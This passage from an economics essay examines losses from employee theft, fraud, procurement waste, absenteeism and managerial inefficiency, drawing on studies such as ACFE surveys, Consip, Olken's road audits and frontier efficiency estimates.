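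The examiners' median estimate of revenue lost to fraud was 6 percent in the first three editions and 5 percent in 2006. It rose to 7 percent in 2008 (Insurance Journal, *Occupational Fraud Costing U.S. Organizations 7% of Revenues, Examiners Report*, 2008), returned to 5 percent by 2012 (Accounting Today, *Organizations Lose 5 Percent of Revenues to Fraud*, 2012), and has stayed there since. Over the last ten of those years, the median loss per case fell from $150,000 to $104,000. The stability of the estimate is weak evidence that it is right. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 percent even when individual opinions change, and many examiners have presumably seen the published figure before they answer. They also earn their living by fighting fraud, and ACFE encourages them to use its findings to sell fraud prevention to managers and clients.

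ACFE multiplies the 5 percent by the value of world output to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion a year. But the 5 percent is a share of revenue, which differs from output. If a farmer sells wheat to a baker for $1 and the baker sells the bread for $3, their combined revenue is $4 while their output is worth only $3. An estimate for a typical organization may also be wrong for the large companies that take in most of the world's revenue. The $5.5 trillion is about 1,600 times the total for the reported cases, so nearly all of it would have to be fraud that no examiner described in the survey.

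*The Impact of Fraud at U.S. Public Companies* (ACFE and Anti-Fraud Collaboration, 2025) allows a rough check of guesses about fraud losses against known losses. Employees and directors of American listed companies reported their own company's known losses and guessed what a typical company loses. The median known loss was 1.07 percent of revenue in 2023 and 1.06 percent in 2024. For a typical company, employees guessed 3 percent, directors guessed 2 percent, and consultants, auditors and others who work with companies from outside guessed 4 percent.

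Undetected fraud could explain the difference, or people may assume that other companies are worse than their own. The known losses also include fraud by customers, suppliers and hackers, all of which the respondents thought more likely than fraud by staff. Known fraud by employees is therefore probably well under 1 percent of revenue at these companies. Even if the true figure were 5 percent and all of it were lost output, removing it would give an output multiple of only 1.05.

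### Missing stock in stores

Retailers can measure theft better because they count their stock. Shrink, the difference between what should be on the shelves and what is, was 1.6 percent of sales at American retailers in 2022, according to Security Management's *Internal Theft Sours Retail Relationships* (2023). EHI Retail Institute's *Inventurdifferenzen 2026* (2026) calculates from a survey of retailers that shrink in Germany was €5.11 billion in 2025, or about 1 percent of sales in physical stores.

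Retailers cannot tell from a stock count who took the goods. German retailers blame their own staff for 17.8 percent of shrink, or €910 million (0.18 percent of sales). They blame customers for almost 60 percent, and suppliers' staff and bookkeeping errors for the rest. The EHI Retail Institute calls this division subjective because so much theft goes undetected. An earlier edition of the National Retail Federation's *National Retail Security Survey* attributed 30 percent of American shrink to employees. Shrink was then 1.44 percent of sales, which would put staff theft at about 0.4 percent of sales.

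The split of missing goods between staff and customers is also opinion, but the total is not, so it puts an upper limit on how much employees could have taken. If they had taken every missing item, the goods would have been worth about 1 percent of sales in Germany and 1.6 percent in the United States. These figures use selling prices, and the goods cost the stores less than that. The limit does not cover money taken from the till, false invoices or bribes from suppliers, because none of these show up as missing goods.

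### Theft monitoring in restaurants

Waiters have a trick called the wagon wheel. A customer pays cash for a soda and leaves. The waiter then uses the restaurant's computer to move that soda to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing, and keeps the first customer's money.

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed software to detect such tricks. The software flagged only the most blatant cases and sent managers a weekly report naming the waiters. The vendor installed it wherever its team was already working rather than where theft was worst, so the researchers could use restaurants still waiting for it as a comparison. The vendor also ran the software on old records, which revealed thefts from before managers received any reports.

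| Per restaurant | Average | Change after installation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged theft per week | $108 | −$24 (22%) |
| Revenue per week | $43,697 | +$2,975 (7%) |
| Drink sales per week | $8,879 | +$927 (10.5%) |
| Tips as a share of the bill | 14.8% | +0.3 percentage points |

Revenue rose by more than 120 times as much as flagged theft fell. Waiters may have been stealing far more than the software could prove, as managers told the researchers. When a waiter stops deleting sales and keeping the cash, recorded revenue rises even though customers eat and drink the same amount. If so, the gain is a transfer from waiters to the restaurant.

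Pierce and colleagues prefer another explanation. The waiters live largely on tips, so when stealing became riskier, they made up the lost income by selling more and serving customers better. The increase in tips fits this. But an extra $2,975 in sales brings in about $440 in tips at the old rate, and the waiters could have earned that all along. A loss of $24 a week, shared among about 15 waiters, would hardly have made them start. The explanation works only if they lost much more than that, so it too requires a lot of hidden theft.

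Waiters may also have thought that managers were now watching everything they did. In the final version of the paper, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) consider both this explanation and the possibility that honest waiters worked harder because they felt more fairly treated. If closer watching explains the result, part of the 7 percent had been lost to shirking, the same kind of loss that the piece-rate and checklist studies measured.

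The restaurants began receiving weekly rankings of their waiters' productivity at about the same time. These rankings probably don't explain much, because bartenders, who were not ranked, improved in similar ways.

If all the extra revenue was new output, it corresponds to a loss share of about 6.5 percent. The true figure is lower to the extent that customers had already been paying the money, and because the restaurants had to buy ingredients for any extra sales. But most of the flagged theft continued, so the software did not recover everything. The owners gained a lot either way. Pierce and colleagues calculate that the extra drinks alone would raise a typical restaurant's profit by at least 36 percent, because margins on drinks are high and restaurants keep only about 3.5 percent of their sales as profit.

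Nearly all of the improvement came from waiters hired before the restaurants installed the software. Waiters with a history of flagged thefts became more likely to leave, but not in the weeks just after a report, so managers were probably not firing them. Some managers said firing them would have meant replacing much of their staff. Theft in these restaurants seems to have depended more on how easy it was than on a few dishonest people.

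### From stolen money to lost output

Suppose a purchasing manager steals $100,000 in a year by approving inflated invoices from a supplier, who passes the extra money back to him. He spends 100 working hours, worth $60 each to the company, on false paperwork. He has to keep using this supplier, whose poor parts cause $25,000 in breakdowns. When the owner finds out, she pays an auditor $20,000 to check future purchases. She also cancels a second warehouse that would have earned $40,000 more than it cost, because she would have to trust someone else to run it.

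| | Company | Manager | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen money | −$100,000 | +$100,000 | 0 |
| Time spent on concealment | −$6,000 | 0 | −$6,000 |
| Breakdowns from poor parts | −$25,000 | 0 | −$25,000 |
| Auditor | −$20,000 | 0 | −$20,000 |
| Canceled warehouse | −$40,000 | 0 | −$40,000 |
| Total | −$191,000 | +$100,000 | −$91,000 |

A fraud examiner would probably report a loss of $100,000. That money is a transfer, so none of it is part of the $91,000 of lost output. The auditor's pay counts as lost output because he could have done useful work elsewhere. If the owner had hired him earlier and he had deterred the theft, the company would have had no fraud to report but would still have paid him.

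The amounts in the example are invented, and researchers know little about the real ones. Only 11 percent of the cases in ACFE's 2026 survey involved no concealment, but ACFE does not measure how much time concealment takes. It also does not measure how much worse a company's purchases become when its buyers take bribes, a problem that affects public projects too.

Spending on prevention is easier to measure than theft itself. German retailers spent €1.70 billion on prevention in 2025, according to EHI Retail Institute, almost twice what they think their staff stole. Much of this was presumably aimed at shoplifters. If the share aimed at staff matches their estimated share of all theft, about a fifth, retailers spent roughly €360 million, or 0.07 percent of sales, on preventing employee theft.

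None of these surveys covers projects that were never carried out, such as the canceled warehouse. Similarly, a shopkeeper who trusts nobody else with the keys may never open a second store, even if it would be very profitable.

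## Waste, bribery and absence in government

When a town hall pays €90 for a €60 office chair, the buyer may be taking kickbacks or may not know what chairs cost. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) call such overspending active waste if it benefits the official who decides, and passive waste if it does not. The invoice looks the same in both cases, so they needed a situation in which corrupt and inept buyers would behave differently.

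### The Italian purchasing agency

In 2000 Italy set up Consip, a central purchasing agency that negotiates prices for standard goods such as desks, paper and laptops. Public bodies can then order at those prices. Ministries officially had to use Consip until 2002, and in 2003 the rule briefly covered all public bodies. But a body could always say that Consip's products did not suit its needs, so in practice it had a choice. Italy's statistical agency collected records of 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005.

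Suppose Consip offers the chair for €60. An inept buyer who has been paying €90 saves his office €30 by switching and gives up nothing. A corrupt buyer who pays €90 and gets €20 back from the supplier would lose that €20 by switching. Bandiera and colleagues found that the offices that paid the most when buying on their own were more likely to use Consip. If bribery explained most of the differences in price, those offices should have been the least likely to use it.

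If every public body had paid as little as the one at the 10th percentile for equivalent goods, spending on them would have fallen by 21 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat, Bandiera and Valletti (2008) found that ministries and other central bodies paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous ones such as universities, with local governments in between. Buying through Consip saved 28 percent on average. Bandiera and colleagues attributed 83 percent of the estimated waste to passive causes. If the same split applies to the 21 percent, bribery accounts for less than 4 percent of spending.

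The split assumes that an inept buyer cares at least a little about his office's budget, since otherwise he would not switch, and that a corrupt buyer earns less from a Consip order than from his usual supplier. It also misclassifies some buyers. An honest buyer who avoids Consip because he wants a sturdier chair is counted as corrupt, and a corrupt buyer is counted as inept if he orders his paper through Consip to avoid suspicion. The estimate covers only standard goods, and bribery is probably more common in construction, where projects differ and an inflated price is harder to spot.

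The 83 percent of waste classed as passive can include waste caused by conflicting aims. Bandiera and colleagues list three causes of passive waste: officials who lack skill, rules that make buying cumbersome, and officials who have no incentive to keep costs down. The last is ordinary moral hazard. A buyer who never calls a second supplier because the money isn't his is shirking. He would also be happy to order from a catalog that saves him the trouble, so the test classifies his waste as passive, as it does an unskilled buyer's.

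Most of the overspending is also a transfer. An office that saves 28 percent could buy 39 percent more chairs with the same budget, but the country as a whole would not gain that many, because the extra money was going to the supplier. Output is lost only if the expensive supplier uses more labor and materials, or if the haggling and paperwork take up time.

### What buyers learned from Consip's prices

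Consip also lowered the prices paid by offices that did not use it. In *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) studied only what public bodies bought on their own. Consip entered the markets for different goods at different times, so they could compare prices before and after each entry, and they found that prices fell by 22 percent.

Lotti and colleagues conclude that prices fell mainly because buyers had learned what a reasonable price was. If suppliers had cut prices only because buyers could threaten to order from Consip instead, prices should have risen when the Consip deal expired. Deals lasted only about five quarters on average, yet prices did not rise when they expired and were still lower at least 11 quarters after Consip had entered the market. The savings came mostly from technically complex goods, such as laptops and projectors,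 and from the half of public bodies that had previously paid the most.

This is consistent with most waste being passive, but doesn't prove it. Lotti and colleagues point out that a published price also makes an inflated invoice look suspicious, so some of the 22 percent may be bribes that officials no longer dared to take.

The earlier estimate that Consip's customers saved 28 percent came from a comparison with outside prices, which Consip had pushed down. Correcting for this raises the saving to 37 percent. But offices that bought elsewhere did not always choose the same brands, and the saving fell to 20 percent once Lotti and colleagues also controlled for brand.

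Some public bodies evade central purchasing. Between 2015 and 2017, Italy made the use of many central contracts compulsory. Research by others, cited in a draft of the same study (Lotti and Spagnolo, 2022), found that public bodies then changed the size and timing of their purchases to avoid buying centrally. They may have been protecting bribes, but they may equally have wanted better goods or a supplier they knew.

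### Individual officials and their offices

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) estimates how much the prices a government pays depend on who does the buying. It uses records of 16 million public purchases in Russia. Some officials buy for several organizations and some organizations use several officials, so the paper can estimate the effect of each separately. Together, officials and organizations accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices for narrowly defined items.

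The 39 percent is a share of the variance in prices, not of the money spent. If prices for an item have a standard deviation of 30 percent, the part due to buyers has a standard deviation of 30 × √0.39, or about 19 percent. A buyer one standard deviation worse than average therefore pays about 19 percent more than the average buyer. Buyers who paid low prices also did better on measures of spending quality, so they were not simply accepting shoddy goods.

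The Russian figure combines honesty, effort and skill. The same rule can also have different effects depending on which officials apply it. Russia gives domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding, which one would expect to raise prices. Best and colleagues found that this preference substantially improved results when ineffective officials ran the auctions, but not when effective ones did.

Francesco Decarolis and co-authors used staff surveys to rate the competence of US federal purchasing offices, in research described in a VoxEU column. Raising every office to the 90th percentile, the level of a NASA research center, would cut cost overruns by about $103,000 per contract, or $13.5 billion in total. They found that cooperation within the office was a key part of competence, so some of the loss that looks like poor skill may be coordination cost.

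### When monitoring raises prices

In Punjab, Pakistan, a government office cannot pay a supplier until monitors from the Accountant General's office approve the bill. The monitors can ask for more documents or delay approval until the end of the fiscal year. Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat tested the effect of loosening this control in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021).

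The experiment randomly assigned 600 procurement officers in 26 districts to four groups. One group got more autonomy. They could spend some cash without prior approval, and monitors could ask them only for documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn a bonus for getting good value, a third got both treatments, and a control group got neither.

Autonomy alone lowered the prices of standard goods by 9 percent with no loss of quality. Bonuses had little effect on average. Autonomy helped most where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the year, and bonuses worked only where the monitor didn't. The reason may be that suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money, and a bonus doesn't enable an officer to remove a delay that the monitor causes.

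If the officers had mostly wanted to steal, giving them more freedom should have raised prices. Since prices fell, the checks must have cost more than they saved, like the checklists that the German bakery chain dropped. Jensen and Meckling's principal pays for monitoring only as long as it is worth the price, but a government has to leave that decision to monitors who are also agents. A monitor in Punjab presumably gets blamed for a theft he failed to stop, but not for the higher prices his delays cause.

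VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a column on the experiment, argues that checking purchases in advance is "probably doing more harm than good" in many places. It favors giving officials more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterward. It also warns that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job, an effect the experiment could not detect because its officers already had the job.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

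Audits after the fact reduced theft in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for construction and had to account for all of it. Officials could steal by arranging inflated receipts with a supplier, or by billing the project for work that villagers had done for free.

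When the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to estimate how much material they contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost during construction, so he also built several test roads where he knew nobody had stolen anything, and adjusted for the normal loss. On average, 24 percent of the reported spending was missing.

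Before construction began, Olken had told 283 of the villages, in subdistricts chosen at random, that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4 percent. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 percent to just under 20. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that this reduction more than justified the cost of the audits.

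Officials who knew an auditor was coming still took almost a fifth of the money, probably because they faced little risk of punishment. The auditors mostly found faulty procedures rather than proof of theft that would stand up in court, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main risk was embarrassment when the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, so some may have replaced theft with nepotism.

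Olken also tried to get villagers to do the monitoring. In some villages his team gave out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither method had a significant effect on total missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages. A villager has a good reason to complain if somebody pockets his pay, but he gains little personally from counting truckloads of gravel. Materials made up about three-quarters of the cost.

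Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed Olken's experiment in a paper also titled *Monitoring Corruption*. They found that monitoring by villagers had a large effect where no special audit was planned and no effect where one was. They suggest that villagers left the monitoring to the auditors. If so, Olken's average understates what villagers can do on their own, and audits are partly a substitute for monitoring by villagers.

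The stolen money is a transfer to the officials, but the village ends up with a thinner road. If each dollar of gravel would have been worth $1.50 to villagers, the missing 24 percent of the road's budget would amount to a net loss of 12 percent of that budget.

### Absent teachers and nurses

A public employee who stays at home takes no bribe and inflates no invoice, but the public loses his work. Nazmul Chaudhury, Jeffrey Hammer and co-authors measured this for *Missing in Action* (2006) by sending surveyors to schools and clinics without warning:

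| Country | Teachers absent | Health workers absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 16% | 35% |
| Ecuador | 14% | Not reported |
| India | 25% | 40% |
| Indonesia | 19% | 40% |
| Peru | 11% | 25% |
| Uganda | 27% | 37% |
| Average | 19% | 35% |

If every absence were a loss, perfect attendance would increase working time by 23% in schools and 54% in clinics. Some absences were legitimate, since people fall ill and governments send teachers to training courses. But absence figures leave out the time lost when staff are present and not working. In Indian government schools, three-quarters of the teachers were present and only about half were teaching.

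Chaudhury and colleagues found that absence was widespread, so a few fictitious employees on the payroll don't explain the high average absence rates. Head teachers and doctors were absent more often than their juniors. Hardly anyone risked dismissal for absence. Of nearly 3,000 head teachers in Indian government schools, only one reported a teacher being fired for repeated absence.

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested a remedy for teacher absence in *Incentives Work* (2012). Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, ran small village schools with one teacher each. In about 60 of them, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of every day, using a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month plus 50 rupees for each day they attended beyond ten. Teachers in a similar number of comparison schools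 earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

Teachers were absent 42 percent of the time in the comparison schools and 21 percent in the schools with cameras, so the schools with cameras had 36 percent more days of teaching. After a year, their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. The pay scheme also made it possible to separate the effect of the money from that of the camera. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer reach his eleventh day, so working another day earned him nothing until the next month began. Such teachers often stayed away at the end of the month and came back at the start of the next, although the camera was there throughout. Duflo and co-authors therefore attributed the higher attendance to the money.

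*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes a similar scheme that failed in government clinics nearby. Nurses had to stamp a register with a machine that recorded the time, and the local health administration was supposed to cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance improved sharply at first. Then the administration excused more and more absences, and after 16 months the scheme had no effect. The machines recorded absences correctly, but superiors did not want to punish the nurses.

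Missed care and teaching reduce output, unlike most of the overpayment for Italian chairs. Counting the missed hours overstates this loss if an absent doctor is treating private patients or an absent teacher is working on his farm.

### Improper payments

Official totals for government waste are often much larger than the losses in these studies, but most of the money has little to do with disloyal staff. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported $162 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2024, about 2.4 percent of federal spending. Improper payments are those the government should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Agencies also count payments they lack the documents to verify.

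More than half of the total came from Medicare and Medicaid, the health programs for older people and for people with low incomes. Medicaid accounted for $31 billion of the improper payments, and insufficient documentation caused 79 percent of that. For example, a state might not have recorded that it checked a patient's income. If the patient was eligible and received the treatment, the government lost nothing.

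Another $16 billion came from the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers that depends on income and children. Its improper payment rate was about 27 percent. A father might claim for a child who lived mostly with her grandmother because he misunderstood the rules or hoped nobody would check. In such a case, the money goes to a member of the public, not a tax official.

Fraud estimates also combine agency costs with losses caused by outsiders. In *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), GAO used a simulation to estimate that the federal government lost between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud from 2018 to 2022. The estimate includes an allowance for undetected fraud and covers the pandemic, when criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits. Part of the loss from such a claim may reflect moral hazard if an official approved it carelessly, but the thief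 was an outsider.

The improper-payment total also leaves out most of the losses that disloyal or careless officials cause. If an office pays €90 for a €60 chair and the invoice matches the contract, the payment counts as proper. A teacher's salary also counts as proper if he stays at home but the register shows him as present.

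## How far ordinary firms fall below the best ones

Studies of theft, absence and overpriced chairs each measure one kind of loss. Economists can also compare whole firms to measure how much less one produces than another from the same labor, equipment and materials. Harvey Leibenstein called this lost output X-inefficiency, whatever its cause. Conflicting aims can cause it, but so can poor coordination or a manager who doesn't know a better method.

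### Monopoly losses and factory visits

When Leibenstein wrote *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966), economists who measured inefficiency mostly studied prices. A monopolist charges too much, so people buy too little of what he sells, and some labor and machinery go to less valuable uses. The paper collected estimates of this kind of loss, most of them tiny. Monopoly cost the United States 0.07 percent of national income in one study and 0.01 percent in another. Tariffs cost Germany 0.18 percent and Britain at most 1 percent. One study of Chile estimated 9 to 15 percent, but it used deliberately extreme guesses instead of data.

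The losses from monopoly pricing are small because they come only from sales that don't happen. Suppose half of national output comes from monopolies that charge 20 percent too much, and customers respond by buying 30 percent less. Customers would have paid between the fair price and the monopoly price for the purchases they gave up, so they lose on average about 10 percent of the price on each one. The total loss is 10 percent of 30 percent of half of national output, or 1.5 percent, and Leibenstein considered these assumptions extreme.

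Suppose the monopolies also let their costs rise by 10 percent because no competitor threatens them. That waste applies to everything they make, so it comes to about 5 percent of national output. *What is X efficiency?*, an online article from peped, describes the difference using the usual supply and demand graph, where the loss from high prices is a small triangle and the loss from high costs is a big rectangle.

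To show that costs could be much too high, Leibenstein used reports from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had sent teams of advisers to factories in several countries. The advisers rearranged shop floors, changed work methods, reduced scrap and sometimes introduced piece rates. As far as Leibenstein could tell, none of these changes required new capital.

| Operation | Increase in productivity | Labor saved per unit |
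|---|---|---|
| Engineering firms, India | 102% | 50% |
| Orange picking, Israel | 91% | 47% |
| Refrigerator assembly, Israel | 75% | 43% |
| Locomotive maintenance, Thailand | 44% | 31% |
| Printing, Indonesia | 30% | 23% |
| Furniture, Malaya | 10% | 9% |
| Cigarettes, Thailand | 5% | 5% |

Leibenstein noted that the savings were often above 25 percent. These were savings of labor and, in some cases, capital, though he called them cost reductions. A factory that spends half its money on materials would therefore cut its total costs by much less.

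The factories may also have been unusual. The monopoly estimates cover whole economies, while the ILO results cover a few dozen operations, and Leibenstein printed only some of those results. He admitted that "Representativeness has not been established", though he saw no sign that the advisers had looked for the worst factories. But the monopoly losses are so small that the comparison holds even if the factories were unusual. If firms producing a tenth of national output could cut their costs by 25 percent, the saving would be 2.5 percent of output, more than every monopoly estimate he collected except Chile's.

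### Stigler's objection

George Stigler replied in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that workers who speed up when offered a piece rate are giving up ease for money. Their output rises, but nobody was wasting anything before. Similarly, a farmer who gets a bigger harvest than his neighbor from the same land and hours probably knows more about farming, and that knowledge is an input the comparison leaves out. Stigler thought economists should not talk about waste until they had a theory of why people make errors.

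Leibenstein (1978), in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, complained that Stigler's case ended in nonscientific appeals. Neither man settled the matter with data. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, counts almost 200 later studies that agree with Leibenstein's theory, but Stigler could have accepted most of their findings without changing his view. They typically find that firms get closer to the best in their industry when competition increases. For example, the average efficiency of Spanish banks rose from 53 to 79 percent between 1985 and 1995, while the government was deregulating them. Stigler could have attributed this increase to bankers giving up some leisure.

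Only one of Stigler's two explanations implies an agency cost. A hired manager who goes home at three is enjoying leisure at the owner's expense, which is a conflict of aims whether or not anyone calls it waste. There is no such conflict when a farmer plants a worse seed because he has never heard of a better one.

Leibenstein believed that both motivation and knowledge mattered, but conceded that they were hard to separate. His best evidence for motivation was that managers often failed to use what they had been told. Some of the mills that the ILO teams had helped in India and Pakistan were back to their old methods a year or more later. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982), he recalled reports of managers who never introduced apparently costless improvements they had heard about. *Why do firms choose to be inefficient?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that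 inefficiency results largely from choices managers make when they face little competition.

### Estimating the frontier

Later economists replaced factory anecdotes with statistics. They estimate a production frontier, the most output that the best observed producers get from given inputs, and then measure how far below it each producer falls. A common model is

output = frontier output × e^*v* × e^−*u*.

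Here *v* is luck and measurement error, which can be positive or negative, and *u* is inefficiency, which can't be negative. Technical efficiency is e^−*u*, the producer's output divided by the frontier output for the same inputs, ignoring luck.

Suppose the best farmers would get 1,000 bushels from a certain amount of land, labor and fertilizer in a normal year. A farmer with *u* = 0.30 gets 1,000 × e^−0.30, or 741 bushels, so his technical efficiency is 0.74. His loss share is 26 percent and his output multiple is 1.35. If bad weather lowers *v* to −0.10, he harvests 670 bushels, but his efficiency is still 0.74.

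A researcher who sees the 670 bushels doesn't know how much of the shortfall was due to weather. Stochastic frontier analysis, one of the two main methods, estimates this from the pattern of harvests across many farms. Luck should raise about as many harvests as it lowers, while inefficiency only lowers them, so a long tail of poor harvests with no matching tail of excellent ones suggests inefficiency. The researcher has to assume a particular statistical distribution for luck and another for inefficiency, and these assumptions can be wrong. Hail can destroy a crop, but no weather triples one, so farmers in a region with a lot of hail will seem inefficient.

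The other method, data envelopment analysis, draws a boundary around the best producers in the data and counts any distance from it as inefficiency, including the part due to luck. Suppose a perfectly efficient neighbor with the same inputs had good weather (*v* = 0.10) and harvested 1,105 bushels. If he sets the boundary, the farmer with 670 bushels scores 0.61 instead of 0.74. One advantage is that researchers don't need to guess a formula linking inputs to output.

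One lucky or misrecorded producer can lower everyone else's score. Aigner et al. allowed for luck in *Stochastic frontier production function models* partly because scores can be extremely sensitive to such outliers. Meller's *Efficiency Frontiers for Industrial Establishments of Different Sizes*, which used the Chilean manufacturing census of 1967, found that about three-quarters of factories were less than half as efficient as the best one in their industry. Outliers may help explain this result.

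### The averages and what moves them

Researchers have estimated frontiers for so many industries that others can average the results. The largest collection here, *A Meta Analysis of Farm Efficiency* (Bravo-Ureta, Jara-Rojas and colleagues, 2017), found a mean technical efficiency of 74.2 percent across 900 estimates from 408 farm studies. *Quantifying the effects of modelling choices on hospital efficiency measures* (Nguyen and Coelli, 2009) averages estimates for hospitals. *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* (Frantz, 2018) reports the results of a review by Allen Berger and David Humphrey covering banks and other financial institutions.

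| Producers | Evidence | Average efficiency | Output multiple (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms worldwide | 408 studies | 74.2% | 1.35 |
| Several sectors in Ghana | 152 publications | 67.6% | 1.48 |
| Financial institutions in 21 countries | 130 studies | 77% | 1.30 |
| Malaysian manufacturers | 8,653 firms | 81.2% | 1.23 |
| Hospitals | 95 studies | 84.1% | 1.19 |

Frantz puts average efficiency across industries at about 80 percent and says that firms could therefore produce 20 percent more. The figure should be 25 percent, because a firm producing 80 percent of its potential output could produce 1.25 times as much.

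The averages can't be used to rank the industries, because they depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison. The highest and lowest scores in Nguyen and Coelli's collection, 98.9 and 52 percent, come from one study that tried different models and measures of hospital work. Adding a hospital to a study can raise the frontier but never lower it, so hospitals tend to look better in small samples. Nguyen and Coelli estimate that going from 30 hospitals to 39 lowers the average score by about one percentage point. Counting more kinds of input and output also raises scores, since a hospital that looks wasteful may be treating sicker patients or training doctors. Most studies count treatments rather than improvements in health, so a hospital that rushes its patients can look efficient.

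*Measuring Bank Efficiency* (Iršová and Havránek, 2010) collected 53 efficiency estimates for American banks, most of them between 80 and 90 percent, and found that the results also depended strongly on study design. Studies with larger samples tended to report higher scores, the opposite of the pattern for hospitals. Frantz lists average scores for Chinese banks ranging from below 50 percent to 97 percent.

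All this makes a precise figure meaningless, but the broad picture is fairly stable. Across 22 reviews of such studies, mostly of farms, transport, banks and hospitals, the average score ranged from 60 to 86 percent. In *Technical efficiency in agriculture*, a review of a decade of farm studies from around the world, Ruzhani and Mushunje (2025) attribute some of the persistent poverty in dry farming regions to inefficient use of inputs.

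Gaps are also large in comparisons that don't estimate a frontier. Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made, on average, 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the ratio was more than five.

The American ratio fits the frontier averages fairly well. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, the median factory produces about 72 percent as much as the one at the 90th percentile. But factory figures usually measure output by its sale price, so a factory with few competitors can look productive because it charges more. They also leave out differences in workers' skill, which Stigler would have counted as an input.

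### Advice for Indian weaving firms

None of these comparisons show whether managers fall short because they don't care or because they don't know better practices. An experiment in India came closer to separating the two. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, studied 17 firms that wove cotton cloth near Mumbai. Many of the plants were dirty and disorganized, and their managers made little use of records on defects or broken machines. An international consulting firm spent a month examining plants at all 17 firms for free. At 11 of them, chosen at random, the consultants stayed another four months to help managers adopt standard practices, such as regular maintenance, careful records of defects and orderly storage of yarn.

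The extra help raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year, which corresponds to a loss share of about 15 percent. Quality improved and the plants kept less yarn in stock. Within three years, the firms that got the help had also opened more plants than the others.

The owning families ran these firms themselves and would have kept the extra profit, so a conflict between owners and top managers can't explain why they had not adopted the practices. Bloom and co-authors concluded that the main reason was a lack of information. Some owners had never heard of a practice, and others did not believe it would be profitable. An owner whose cloth was no worse than his neighbors' saw little reason to start tracking defects.

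Conflicting aims still mattered in two ways. Some of the practices helped owners monitor and reward their staff. Defect records, for example, could show which weavers were careless, so part of the 17 percent may have come from less shirking. The owners also feared that outside managers would steal, so they gave senior posts only to relatives. As a result, the number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did, and well-run firms could not grow quickly enough to drive out badly run ones.

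The researchers returned in 2017 and published the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants that had received the extra help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used more of the practices than the comparison plants and performed better. The firms had copied many of the practices to their other plants, but few of the practices had spread to other firms.

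When firms dropped practices, the most common explanations included a manager's departure and directors' lack of time. A mill can lose its knowledge of a new method when the only manager who understood it leaves, which may explain why the mills that disappointed the ILO's advisers abandoned methods they had used. Leibenstein attributed this to a lack of motivation, because he thought managers who had already used a method must know how to use it.

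The 17 percent estimate is rough because it comes from only 17 firms, and weaving near Mumbai may have had more room for improvement than most industries. It is still good evidence that a firm can fall well below the frontier even when the people in charge have a strong incentive to reach it.

### The best firms have shirkers too

The gap between ordinary firms and the best ones reflects differences in luck and skill as well as conflicting aims. It also leaves out conflicts within the best firms, as do Depken and colleagues' estimates of agency cost. Even Safelite, the largest firm in its industry, got about 20 percent more work from the same installers when it changed how it paid them.

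Suppose two firms have the same inputs and could each make 100 units if everyone shared the same aims and knew the best methods:

| | Best observed firm | Ordinary firm |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable output | 100 | 100 |
| Lost to conflicting aims | 15 | 20 |
| Lost to poor methods | 0 | 16 |
| Actual output | 85 | 64 |

The ordinary firm's technical efficiency is 64/85, or about 75 percent, which is close to the average for farms. A researcher who blamed the whole gap on conflicting aims would estimate the loss from them at 25 percent of frontier output. If he could somehow remove the effect of poor methods, the remaining gap would be 5 units, or 6 percent. The true loss is 20 percent of what the firm could make, which differs from both estimates.

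The estimate that Italian public bodies would have saved 21 percent by matching the 10th-percentile price has the same problem, because the offices that paid least may also have had some careless buyers. The frontier gap also can't be added to other estimates without double counting. For farms, the 26 percent gap already includes the output lost because sharecroppers keep only half the crop.

A loss that every firm shares equally doesn't lower any firm's score. If all the firms in an industry lost 20 percent of their output to shirking and were otherwise perfect, each would be on the frontier and score 100 percent. The same would be true if they all spent a fifth of the working day in unnecessary meetings.

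## Time spent on meetings, messages and administration

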